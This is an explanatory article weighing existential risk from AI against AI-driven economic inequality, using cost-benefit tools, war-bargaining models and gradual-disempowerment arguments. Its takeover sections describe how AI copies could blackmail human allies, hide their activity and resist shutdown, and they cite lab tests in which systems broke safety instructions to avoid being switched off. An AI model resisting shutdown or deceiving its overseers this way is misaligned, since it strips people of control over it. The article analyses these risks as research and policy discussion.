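# Existential risk from AI and economic inequality: how the two harms are compared

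## The two harms and the tools for comparing them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Economic inequality is the unequal distribution of income, consumption or wealth within or between countries, and AI may widen it. Researchers, governments and AI companies worry about both but disagree about which deserves more attention and money.

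One side of this dispute holds that the harms differ in kind. If humans lose a conflict with autonomous AI systems, civilisation may end, along with any chance to repair the damage. Inequality, however severe, harms people in a civilisation that can still change its laws and taxes. On this view, a fairly small chance of civilisation ending can outweigh near-certain harm from inequality. Some opponents answer that economic harm is already measurable, while the conflict remains conjecture. Others answer that extreme inequality could itself become permanent, which would make the two harms less distinct.

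The conflict would result from misalignment, a difference between the goals an AI system pursues and the goals people want it to pursue. In the worst case, which researchers call AI takeover, AI systems would gain so much power over the world that humans could no longer overrule them.

Official assessments cover both harms, though listing them together is not the same as comparing them. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns in its executive summary that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that AI may shift wealth "from labour to capital". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that over 100 experts helped to write, lists loss of control under malfunctions and labour-market effects under systemic risks.

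### The good, the bad and the ugly

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, studies transformative AI, meaning AI that can do all, or nearly all, economically valuable work better than people. He sorts its economics into the good, the bad and the ugly.

The benefit is economic growth. For most of history, land was the scarce input to production and human labour was cheap. During the Industrial Revolution, machines multiplied faster than workers, so labour became the scarce input, and living standards in advanced economies rose about twentyfold. AI that can do human work would remove that scarcity, because a firm could add labour by building another server farm or robot. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, reports scenarios from his work with Donghyun Suh in which output grows more than tenfold in 20 years. By contrast, Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts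 Institute of Technology has estimated that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth.

Korinek lists labour-market disruption and inequality under the bad. Better technology and additional machines both make workers more productive and push wages up, while automation pulls the wage for a task down towards the cost of a machine that can do it. The upward forces can outweigh automation for a long time. In one of his simulations, total wages rise until machines do roughly 80% of tasks, then collapse, and almost all income goes to the owners of capital. The 80% figure depends on the parameters he chose, but the pattern matters more, because it means that rising wages in the early years would be poor evidence about wages later. Korinek adds that work is most people's main source of income and use of time, and that rising inequality may erode democracy, which would allow inequality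 to rise further.

The "ugly" is the danger from AI itself, including misalignment. Korinek says he has little to offer here. He describes the central problem as a trade-off between the expected harm from disaster and the expected benefits of AI, which could kill people but could also help them live much longer. He provides simulated paths for output and wages for the "good" and the "bad", but describes the trade-off in the "ugly" only in words. That imbalance is fairly typical of economics on this subject, though some growth models have begun to correct it.

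### What makes a risk existential

An early definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which describes an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom separated such risks from "endurable" ones, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade. He classed these as endurable only because humanity could eventually recover, and he noted that they would be terminal for many of the people caught in them.

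Toby Ord, another philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", a phrase that Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes from his book. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) divides such catastrophes into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form. Economic inequality can overlap with existential risk in the case of dystopia. A rich and technically advanced society might qualify if most people in it had permanently lost any means of improving their position. Gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them, is one proposed route to such a state.

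*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) defines an existential catastrophe as any event that is nearly as bad as premature extinction, or worse. The benchmark is premature extinction because humanity will die out eventually, if only from the heat death of the universe. A simpler definition that counted only extinction would leave out an oppressive world regime that never fell, which could also destroy most of the value of the future without killing everyone.

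The benchmark rests on contested ethics, as she points out. Totalists judge an outcome by adding up the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives, so they count all the people whom extinction would prevent from being born. On a "person-affecting" view, how bad an outcome is depends on whether it is bad for someone, so it is less clear that these people's absence is a loss. Two people can therefore agree on the probability of extinction and still disagree enormously about how bad it would be.

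It is hard to know whether a harm is permanent. If a totalitarian government took over the world and looked immovable, people living shortly afterwards could not be certain that it would last, so they could not be certain that the takeover had destroyed humanity's potential. Any claim that a distribution of wealth has become permanent is uncertain for the same reason.

### What inequality is, and what it is not

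Economists usually describe inequality by each group's share of income, which is what people receive in a year, or of wealth, which is what they own minus their debts. According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, the top tenth of earners worldwide receive more income than everyone else combined, and the poorest half receive less than 10%. Wealth is even more concentrated. The richest tenth own three-quarters of it, and the poorest half own 2%. Fewer than 60,000 people own three times as much as the poorest half.

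One common measure of inequality within a country is the average income of the top tenth divided by that of the bottom half. If the top tenth receive 50% of the country's income and the bottom half receive 10%, the ratio is 25, because the top tenth have five times the income and a fifth as many people. Incomes also differ between countries, averaging about €125 a day in North America and Oceania and €10 in Sub-Saharan Africa.

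Inequality can rise without a rise in unemployment, although debates about AI often conflate the two. If AI lowers the demand for labour while most adults still need to work, Korinek expects wages to fall and the number of jobs to stay about the same once the market has adjusted. Inequality could then rise steeply near full employment, and employment figures alone would not show it.

Absolute poverty differs from inequality because it concerns whether people can meet their needs, regardless of how much others own. The World Inequality Lab calculates that since the 1990s the wealth of billionaires and centi-millionaires (people with at least $100 million) has grown by about 8% a year, nearly twice the rate for the poorest half of the world. The poorest half gained a little but fell further behind. AI might repeat this on a much larger scale, and whether that would count as a harm depends on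 whether one objects to inequality itself or only to poverty.

Of the concepts related to economic inequality, concentrated political power matters most to the claim that inequality could become permanent. Money buys influence. In France and South Korea, for example, the richest tenth of citizens provide most political donations. But a dictator can also rule absolutely over a population with equal wealth, and some very unequal countries change governments by election. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists mass unemployment and power concentration as separate risks. Separating economic inequality from political power makes it easier to see that inequality would be permanent only if the people at the top could block every later attempt to undo it.

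### Where the harms differ

Grey and Segerie also grade risks by severity. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects around a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible, and they place mass unemployment from automation in that class, alongside the Black Death and the 1918 influenza pandemic. They rank existential risks higher because humanity would have no chance to learn from the mistake. This grading fits the claim that the harms differ in kind, but they assume that economic harm is recoverable, which the critics dispute.

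Inequality already exists, but comparing the probability of the two harms requires estimating how much inequality AI will add, which is uncertain. In January 2024 the International Monetary Fund judged that AI will "likely worsen overall inequality" unless policymakers act, according to Computer Weekly. Bengio and colleagues describe economists as split between those who expect new jobs to offset the losses and those who expect much lower employment and wages. Views differ even more on loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. According to a summary by ASIS International, a security professionals' body, some experts call it implausible and others consider it likely enough to take seriously.

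Any probability also needs a time span. An annual extinction rate (h) of 0.1% adds up to a chance of about 9.5% over a century, while a one-time extinction probability (δ) of 0.1% stays at 0.1%.

**Scale.** Extinction would kill about eight billion people and prevent all future generations, which a totalist counts as a further loss. Inequality can affect as many living people, but most of them lose only part of their income, security or health. It also kills some people, because poverty shortens lives.

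**Reversibility.** Taxes and transfers cut income gaps by more than 30% in Europe and in North America and Oceania, which is good evidence that governments can reduce inequality when they choose to. But this evidence comes from economies that need workers and can tax their wages. Korinek warns that much of the tax base is now labour income, so a collapse in wages would shrink public revenue just as demands on it grew. He also sees no effective mechanism for compensating countries that lose from AI. Inequality between countries may therefore be harder to reverse than inequality within them.

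**Who bears the harm.** Extinction would harm everyone, whereas inequality benefits some people, who then have a reason to defend it. But the risk of extinction is also unequal because, as Korinek points out, a handful of executives now make the decisions that create it. They would keep a large part of the gains if AI goes well, and everyone would suffer if it goes badly. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality.

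**Measurement.** Analysts can track income and wealth year by year, but they have only a short record of AI's own effect. Using evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Extinction has no past cases to count, so researchers can observe only possible preconditions. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. By July 2026 the United Nations panel saw evidence accumulating that AI agents violate instructions, and it cited laboratory tests in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Such behaviour makes one step towards a takeover more credible, but it isn't enough to estimate the probability of the whole sequence.

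Both bodies describe the resulting "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt measures that do not work, but if it waits for firm evidence, it may act too late. The dilemma is worse for extinction, because the conclusive evidence would be the extinction itself.

### The basic tools

Cost-benefit analysis offers a way to weigh unlike harms, and most of it rests on a handful of ideas.

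**Expected value** is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing eight billion lives has an expected loss of 80 million lives. At 0.01%, the expected loss is 800,000. Even a tiny cut in extinction risk can therefore look extremely valuable, but the result depends heavily on a probability that nobody can check against past cases.

**The value of a statistical life** puts a price on small changes in the risk of death. Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. The official US figure was roughly $10 million for 2016 and 2017. The table in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation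 of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now lists $14.2 million for 2025, which makes avoiding the same risk worth $142,000 per person. Both calculations apply a value based on much smaller risks to a 1% risk, and both include only people who are alive now.

**Willingness to pay** is the broader idea behind that price. It is the most a person or society would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a risk. If a worker earning $50,000 a year would give up at most $2,000 of it to insure her wage against automation, her willingness to pay is $2,000, or 4% of her income. The measure applies to both lost wages and deaths, so it can express both harms in dollars. Its weakness is that rich people can offer more without caring more. The US figure for a statistical life rises with real incomes, and the same method would give a lower value in a poorer population. The measure therefore reflects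 existing inequality. Some economists correct for this with distributional weights, which count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person.

**Utility curvature (γ)** describes how fast the value of extra consumption falls as a person gets richer. In the standard formula, an extra dollar is worth *c*<sup>−γ</sup> to someone who consumes *c*. If γ is 0, an extra dollar is worth the same to a person living on $10,000 a year as to one living on $100,000. If γ is 1, it is worth ten times as much to the poorer person, and if γ is 2, a hundred times as much.

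Raising γ makes both harms look worse, so it can't be used to stress only one. Inequality looks worse because an extra dollar does much less good for a rich person than for a poor one. A higher γ also makes a gamble on AI look worse, because people who are already comfortable gain little from becoming far richer and still have their lives to lose. The economist Charles Jones builds his utility function around this second effect.

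**Discounting** gives future welfare less weight than present welfare. At a discount rate of 3% a year, harm to 1,000 people a century from now counts as much as the same harm to about 52 people today. At 1%, it counts as much as harm to about 370. The choice of rate hardly affects a comparison over the next ten years, but it can decide the result when one harm is supposed to last forever, whether that harm is a permanent class divide or the loss of future generations.

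### What kinds of evidence can settle

Most of these quantities are disputed, and different methods bear on different ones.

| Kind of evidence | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Whether AI conflict could end civilisation, or inequality become permanent, and under which conditions | How likely those conditions are |
| Formal models | How much extinction risk a society would accept for faster growth, given its values | Whether the assumed risk and growth are realistic |
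| Cost-benefit calculation | How much a reduction in either harm is worth | The probabilities that go into the sum |
| Field observation | What AI has already done to workers, and how AI agents have misbehaved | Harms with no precedent |
| Expert judgement | How likely specialists think each harm is, and how they rank the two | Whether they forecast such events well |
| Surveys and experiments with the public | What people fear, and whether concern about one harm displaces concern about the other | The true size of either harm |

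Field observation needs particular care because it can capture wage losses and the failures of AI agents that people manage to contain, but a lost conflict with AI might leave nobody to record it. Field data will therefore always show more economic harm than existential harm, whichever is the greater danger.

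## How conflict between humans and autonomous AI could end civilisation

The argument that humans could lose a war with AI has five steps:

1. AI systems become able to make and carry out long plans without human direction.
2. Some of these systems are misaligned.
3. More resources help with almost any goal and shutdown prevents it, so the systems gather resources and resist shutdown.
4. Humans and AI systems then compete for energy, raw materials and computing power.
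5. The stronger side wins for good, and that side is the AI.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, call this the Problem of Power-Seeking. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out Joe Carlsmith's well-known version of the problem and then argues against it. Carlsmith adds that companies will have strong incentives to build such systems, and that a misaligned system may look attractive enough to release.

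### From a goal to a conflict

Companies are already working towards AI that acts alone. OpenAI's charter describes its aim as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system would be a serious opponent only if it could also reason strategically, by predicting what others will do and planning around it. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that an AI without strategic reasoning would not foresee that people might switch it off.

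AI systems can develop misaligned goals during training because developers reward certain behaviour rather than writing a goal directly into the system. The system may learn to pursue something that only happened to go along with the rewarded behaviour. In one case Salib and Goldstein describe, researchers trained a system to race a boat in a video game and rewarded it for hitting balloons along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same balloons, and never finished the race. Another system learned to collect apples and shields in a world full of monsters. In a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields even though they were useless. Neither system was dangerous, but both learned the wrong goal from a reward that seemed sensible.

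Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals call for the same means. An AI trying to cure cancer and an AI trying to make money both need computers, and neither can succeed once someone switches it off. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner list four such means in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026): preserving oneself and one's goals, acquiring resources, becoming more efficient, and learning more.

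Growiec and Prettner state that an AI takeover requires no "consciousness" or "hostility", only a conflict between the AI's objectives and those of humans over something such as energy or computing power. For example, an AI that ran data centres for its own project would use electricity that people wanted for other purposes.

People may also hand much of the power to AI themselves. Growiec and Prettner expect firms to leave more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper and faster, and expect firms that insist on human approval to lose business to those that do not. This could gradually disempower humans without any fighting. But if a conflict did come, AI systems might already be running factories, networks and weapons.

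### How AI could win

Many accounts of takeover assume an AI far more intelligent than any person. Holden Karnofsky argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems of roughly human ability could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

He supposes that the first AI able to do whatever a person can do from a computer arrives around 2036. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so its developer could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That many copies would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and work out how to run more copies on each one, so their number might soon reach billions.

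Karnofsky argues that AI systems could keep humans from unplugging them by recruiting or blackmailing human allies, renting servers through those allies, and hiding their real activity behind work that looked normal. They could wait until they controlled enough property and weapons to defend themselves. He expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough, because in civil wars and revolutions people quickly go from peace to fighting once they see a chance of success.

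The weak point is his stated assumption that AI systems around the world coordinate against humans. If half of them sided with humans, much of their advantage in numbers would disappear. Growiec and Prettner give one reason to expect coordination, which is that developers can copy software perfectly and a small lead in intelligence may compound until one system dominates the others. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) treats the same issue as an opportunity, because AI systems built to think in very different ways may find it hard to act together.

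Karnofsky says that if mass unemployment or propaganda were the biggest danger from AI, he would probably work on helping people in low-income countries today instead. He thinks that speculative threats deserve attention only when the stakes are enormous, because forecasts about technology often fail and civilisation has come through world wars without seeming close to collapse. His choice of work reflects the view that the end of civilisation differs in kind from AI's other harms. His argument depends heavily on AI having some reason to fight humans, a question that he leaves for later essays.

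### Why a deal might fail

Most conflicts of interest do not end in war, because fighting is costly and risky. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that, under very broad conditions, there is some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting.

Suppose that humans and an AI dispute resources worth a total of 1. The AI has a 0.2 chance of winning a war, and war costs each side 0.1. Fighting is worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to the AI and 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to humans. Any deal that gives humans between 0.7 and 0.9 is better for both sides than war.

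One reason rational opponents still fight is that each knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and each has an incentive to bluff. If humans put the AI's chance of winning at 0.2 but the AI puts it at 0.5, humans might hold out for 0.7 of the prize and the AI for 0.4. These demands add up to 1.1, so no division satisfies both. Fearon gives the example of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, when Russian leaders felt almost certain of victory while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because they would have dismissed any claim of strength as a boast, and explaining the war plan might have ruined it. An AI whose strength depended on an undiscovered security flaw would face the same problem.

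Goldstein expects humans and AI to disagree unusually widely about their chances of winning a war against each other. There has never been such a war, and nobody knows how to convert a score on an AI test into a chance of victory. People who regard AI as a docile tool may put their own chance at 100% and so see no reason to bargain.

War can also break out when both sides agree on the odds of winning, if one of them cannot make a believable promise. Suppose both know that the AI's chance of winning will rise from 0.2 to 0.7 as it improves.

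| | AI's chance of winning | War is worth to the AI | War is worth to humans | Humans' share in a deal that both would keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| After the shift | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

Fighting now is worth 0.7 to humans. After power shifts to the AI, it could get 0.6 by fighting, so it would keep only a deal that leaves humans at most 0.4. It might promise them 0.8 today, but no court could hold it to that. Humans therefore do better by attacking while they are strong, and an AI that foresees the attack has a reason to strike first.

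This sum ignores anything the AI hands over before the shift. If humans took the whole prize until then and 0.4 of it afterwards, peace would match the 0.7 from fighting only if half of the total value at stake came before the shift. Fearon's own condition for a preventive war already counts the largest possible early transfer:

*b p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *b*)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising side's chances of winning before and after the shift, *c* is the damage the declining side suffers from fighting, and *b* is the weight both sides give to each period relative to the one before. If both sides care about the distant future almost as much as the present, *b* is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to 0, so even a moderate shift in power can lead to war.

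The rising side can sometimes escape the trap by giving up part of its new strength. For an AI, that might mean accepting a limit on its computing power, and Goldstein proposes that humans cap the growth of AI capabilities for much the same reason. Such bargains are hard to reach when the disputed thing is itself a source of power. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker from then on and must trust people not to use it. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it did not trust Stalin to stop there. Powell (2006) argues that when such things seem impossible to divide, the underlying problem is one of commitment.

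The example also assumes that humans are indifferent to risk. By attacking, they reject a peace worth up to 0.4 for a gamble with a 20% chance of total defeat. If defeat means extinction, many people would rather take the 0.4, and a society with high utility curvature (γ) would accept a much worse peace rather than fight. Fearon points out that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. Here that peace would be a very unequal division of the world between humans and AI, so a dispute over distribution could start an existential war.

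A much stronger AI would have less reason to offer humans anything. As its chance of winning approaches 1 and its cost of fighting approaches 0, the share it would leave to humans also approaches 0. Goldstein therefore limits his analysis to AI of roughly human power, and compares the case of a much stronger AI to people stepping on ant-hills.

### Mutual attack, and trade as a way out

Salib and Goldstein start from a more pessimistic model. They treat humans and AI as two players who can either attack or ignore each other, with these payoffs:

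| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans ignore AI** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking gets a side 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other stays peaceful. Both therefore attack and get 2,000 in total, when peace would have given them 6,000.

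The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Salib and Goldstein defend the order by pointing to current law, which treats AI as property. An owner may delete or retrain a system whose goals are slightly wrong, and the police and courts would support the owner, so the AI can expect to lose whatever it is pursuing. A small act of resistance would not help, because an AI that killed a single chief executive would face reprisals from a much larger group of people. Each side therefore has reason to launch an all-out attack.

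Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. A treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be worthless, since a breach would leave nobody to enforce it. But the two sides could make billions of small trades, such as exchanging computing time for a cancer cure, and the prospect of further trade would make peace more valuable. If the payoff from peace rose above 5,000 for each side, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. But if the other payoffs stayed the same, attacking would still be the best reply to an attack, so peace would depend on each side trusting the other not to attack. Humans would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could remain useful trading partners long after AI surpassed them, but they concede that the most powerful systems may not need anything from humans.

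Fearon's work offers some support for Salib and Goldstein's pessimism and some reason to doubt it. He describes two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings cannot deter them, because a dead man cannot retaliate. Yet Fearon doubted that this logic alone had caused many wars. European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of striking first in July 1914, but they had previously lived at peace with the same weapons. He thought it more plausible that such advantages make other disputes harder to settle. This claim is weaker than Salib and Goldstein's but has better historical support.

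### Would AI pursue that much power?

These models assume an AI willing to fight humans for what it wants. Thorstad questions whether the usual arguments give us reason to expect one. He distinguishes the claim that power would help an AI achieve many goals from the claim that the AI will pursue power, and both from the claim that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He thinks defenders of the takeover argument need the last claim but mostly argue for the first. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

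Misalignment would not necessarily lead to catastrophe, because it comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to value human control far too little, or value something else enough to outweigh losing that control. Thorstad accepts that training can produce wrong goals, but argues that most of the striking examples involve very simple systems. Language models understand instructions much better. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being superintelligent with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

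He also challenges a mathematical argument for instrumental convergence that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Suppose an AI can either shut down or enter a room and then choose between two places to stay. It could rank these three final outcomes in six orders. Shutdown comes first in only two of them, so most rankings favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, for most ways of shuffling the rewards among outcomes, it is better to keep more options open.

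Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the AI does something like counting sheep and can never leave. With ten such states and two places in the room, the AI's favourite outcome lies in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve. If counting outcomes predicts behaviour, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. But if a sophisticated AI would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, we can't predict much about what it will do by counting outcomes. Training also doesn't set an AI's values at random, just as someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her didn't come to that preference by luck, however many crimes were available.

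This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but there are other arguments for the same conclusion. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, holds that disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals, so AI with such goals will try to do it. In this brief form, the argument relies on the inference that Thorstad rejects. Salib and Goldstein's account of fear is harder for him to answer. An AI with modest ambitions might attack because it expected people to destroy it and saw no safer way to protect its goal. Thorstad could reply that an AI with decent values would accept shutdown, but the dispute would then be about how reliably training instils such values.

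His conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence on that point, because a system can explain why an act is wrong and still do it. The laboratory tests that the United Nations panel cited also give reason to doubt that AI would accept shutdown. Thorstad attacks the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek catastrophic power, but Carlsmith's premise is only that some would. A few might be enough, though they would have to defeat humans and any AI systems that took the humans' side. Thorstad shows that two leading arguments fail to establish the danger, but he does not show that its probability is low.

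### Does AI power mean human disempowerment?

Even if AI systems gained great power, humans would not automatically lose theirs. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes the power to do things from power over others. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and influential while making other people healthier and more capable. Instrumental convergence concerns the power to do things, so it does not by itself show that humans would end up worse off.

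Bales describes three ways AI could harm humanity. It could dominate people by exercising illegitimate control over what they do, incapacitate them by taking away what they need to build good lives, or disenfranchise them by leaving them without influence over the direction of civilisation.

Dominating humans makes sense for an AI only within a limited range of ability, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system cannot control people, and a very strong one may have no use for their labour and nothing to fear from them. Inside the zone, trade may still serve the AI better than force, because humans would fight back with whatever AI systems they controlled.

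A very powerful AI could still ruin people without trying to control them, by taking the land and energy they depend on. Bales thinks this is most likely if the AI's goals are very broad in scope. An AI that has to advise on one stock trade within the next minute needs few resources, but one trying to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could always use more.

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the writers most worried about takeover, assume that AI will be far more capable than humans and have goals of this unlimited kind. Bales concludes that the case for disempowerment is fairly strong if one grants those assumptions. However, he considers the existing arguments for them speculative and guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. In his analysis, the most extreme outcomes depend on more conditions than the five-step argument suggests.

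### When defeat would be permanent

A war with AI could kill billions of people and still be what Bostrom called endurable, because humans might win and the survivors could rebuild. In the worked example, humans have an 80% chance of winning if they fight early.

Civilisation is less likely to recover from a war between humans and AI if the war becomes total, whoever wins. Human enemies often limit their wars by observing boundaries that both can recognise, such as a coastline, a ban on gas or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein fears that a war with AI would lack such boundaries, because AI may have no civilians or cities that humans could agree to spare in return for their own, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. In his illustration, a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war only 0.1, but each side still chooses total war if it expects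 the other to do so.

A victorious AI would also have to run power stations, mines and chip factories without people. If it won before it could do this, it would need human workers, who would have some leverage over it.

After a takeover, an AI would have to stay in power. Growiec and Prettner expect a takeover to be irreversible because AI's abilities would keep growing much faster than human ones. Bales considers the possibility that an AI with narrow goals suppresses humans until it is too powerful for them to threaten, then leaves them alone. A rival AI might also overthrow the first, though that would not necessarily return control to people.

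Extinction would rule out recovery, but humanity could also survive and still lose its potential. Bales imagines a future in which people keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy. Those people might live well in their own society but have no say in nearly everything that happens afterwards. Whether that would be an existential catastrophe depends on how good a civilisation the AI systems built, and on how much of humanity's potential lay beyond Earth.

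## How extreme inequality could itself become permanent

Several economists and AI researchers describe how people could lose their say over the future through ordinary decisions about hiring, investment and government, without AI systems winning a war. If they are right, severe inequality could turn into an existential catastrophe, and it makes less sense to weigh the two as separate harms.

If AI does most work more cheaply than people, income moves from wages to the owners of machines. People without jobs cannot strike and pay little tax, and a state with robot soldiers does not need them in its army. Companies and governments then have less reason to care what most people want, while the owners can afford to protect their position. The prediction that income would shift this way rests on fairly standard economics, but the claim that nobody could ever reverse the result is much more speculative.

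### When capital stops needing workers

In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that, without strong redistribution, wealth tends to become more concentrated with each generation, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay by an economist and a podcaster, concludes that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Until now, capital, meaning machines, buildings and everything else productive apart from labour, has needed workers. A person with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, the return on each unit fell and wages rose. If robots could swing the hammers themselves, accumulating capital would no longer have this equalising effect.

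A standard formula shows how much depends on whether machines can replace people:

capital income ÷ labour income = *A* (*K*/*L*)<sup>ρ</sup>

The parameter ρ reflects how easily capital and labour can replace each other. If capital earns 30% of all income and capital per worker then grows a hundredfold, capital's share falls to about 4% when ρ is −0.5 but rises to about 81% when ρ is 0.5. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies as evidence that capital has been a poor substitute for labour, at least in the United States, which corresponds to a negative ρ. They expect full automation to make ρ positive.

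Most people own little of the capital that would gain. Economists often measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth, and Trammell and Patel put it well above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which don't help build robots. Trammell and Patel suggest the coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

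Differences in saving would widen the gap further. If two families start with equal fortunes that earn 10% a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends half its income, the first will be ten times as rich as the second after 50 years and a hundred times as rich after a century. The rich can also buy into private companies that are closed to small investors, and such companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine cheap labour with imported machines.

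The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right*, disputes two of the essay's claims, that labour's share of income will go to zero and that only a global tax on capital could then contain inequality. He found it hard to separate the questions involved, such as how fast equipment wears out and who really ends up paying a tax. Zvi Mowshowitz, criticising the essay in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated assumptions, some of them false. In January 2026 Trammell and Patel clarified their assumption of "full automation". They mean that production no longer requires labour, though people might still work and wages might even be very high. Their forecast is therefore about shares of income and is compatible with the end of poverty.

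### Strikes, taxes and soldiers

A smaller share of income matters more if people lose political influence along with it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people keep institutions serving their interests both deliberately, by voting, boycotting and striking, and without trying, because economies and states cannot run without them. Labour has earned about 60% of US national income for over a century. People have never seen an economy that did not need them, so they can easily underrate how much being needed has protected them.

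Strikes would lose their force once an employer could replace the strikers with software. Citizens could also lose the influence they have as taxpayers. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens, which political scientists call rentier states, can ignore most of the population and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. Armies and police forces also restrain governments today, because their members come from the population and can refuse orders. Robots that replaced them would not have those ties to the population.

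Kulveit and colleagues doubt that redistribution would solve the problem. If the state taxed AI and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. The payments would relieve poverty, but they would give the government new leverage over its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which workers are displaced and people end up unable to meet basic needs. On this account, even today's rich could lose out, because AI systems would take over investment decisions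 and some might in effect own themselves.

### Carvalho's elite

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) worries more about the people who control AI than about AI itself. He explores a "tail risk" (an unlikely but extreme outcome) in which companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs as well as any human across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

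In his scenario, governments competing with China exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, and subsidise and protect them. The companies use these advantages to buy energy suppliers, chip makers and logistics firms. Once other businesses have reorganised around AI and dismissed their staff, the AI companies can raise prices and take most of the profit. Workers would have lost the power to strike, while the owners of AI could cause the equivalent of a national strike by cutting off a whole country's access to it.

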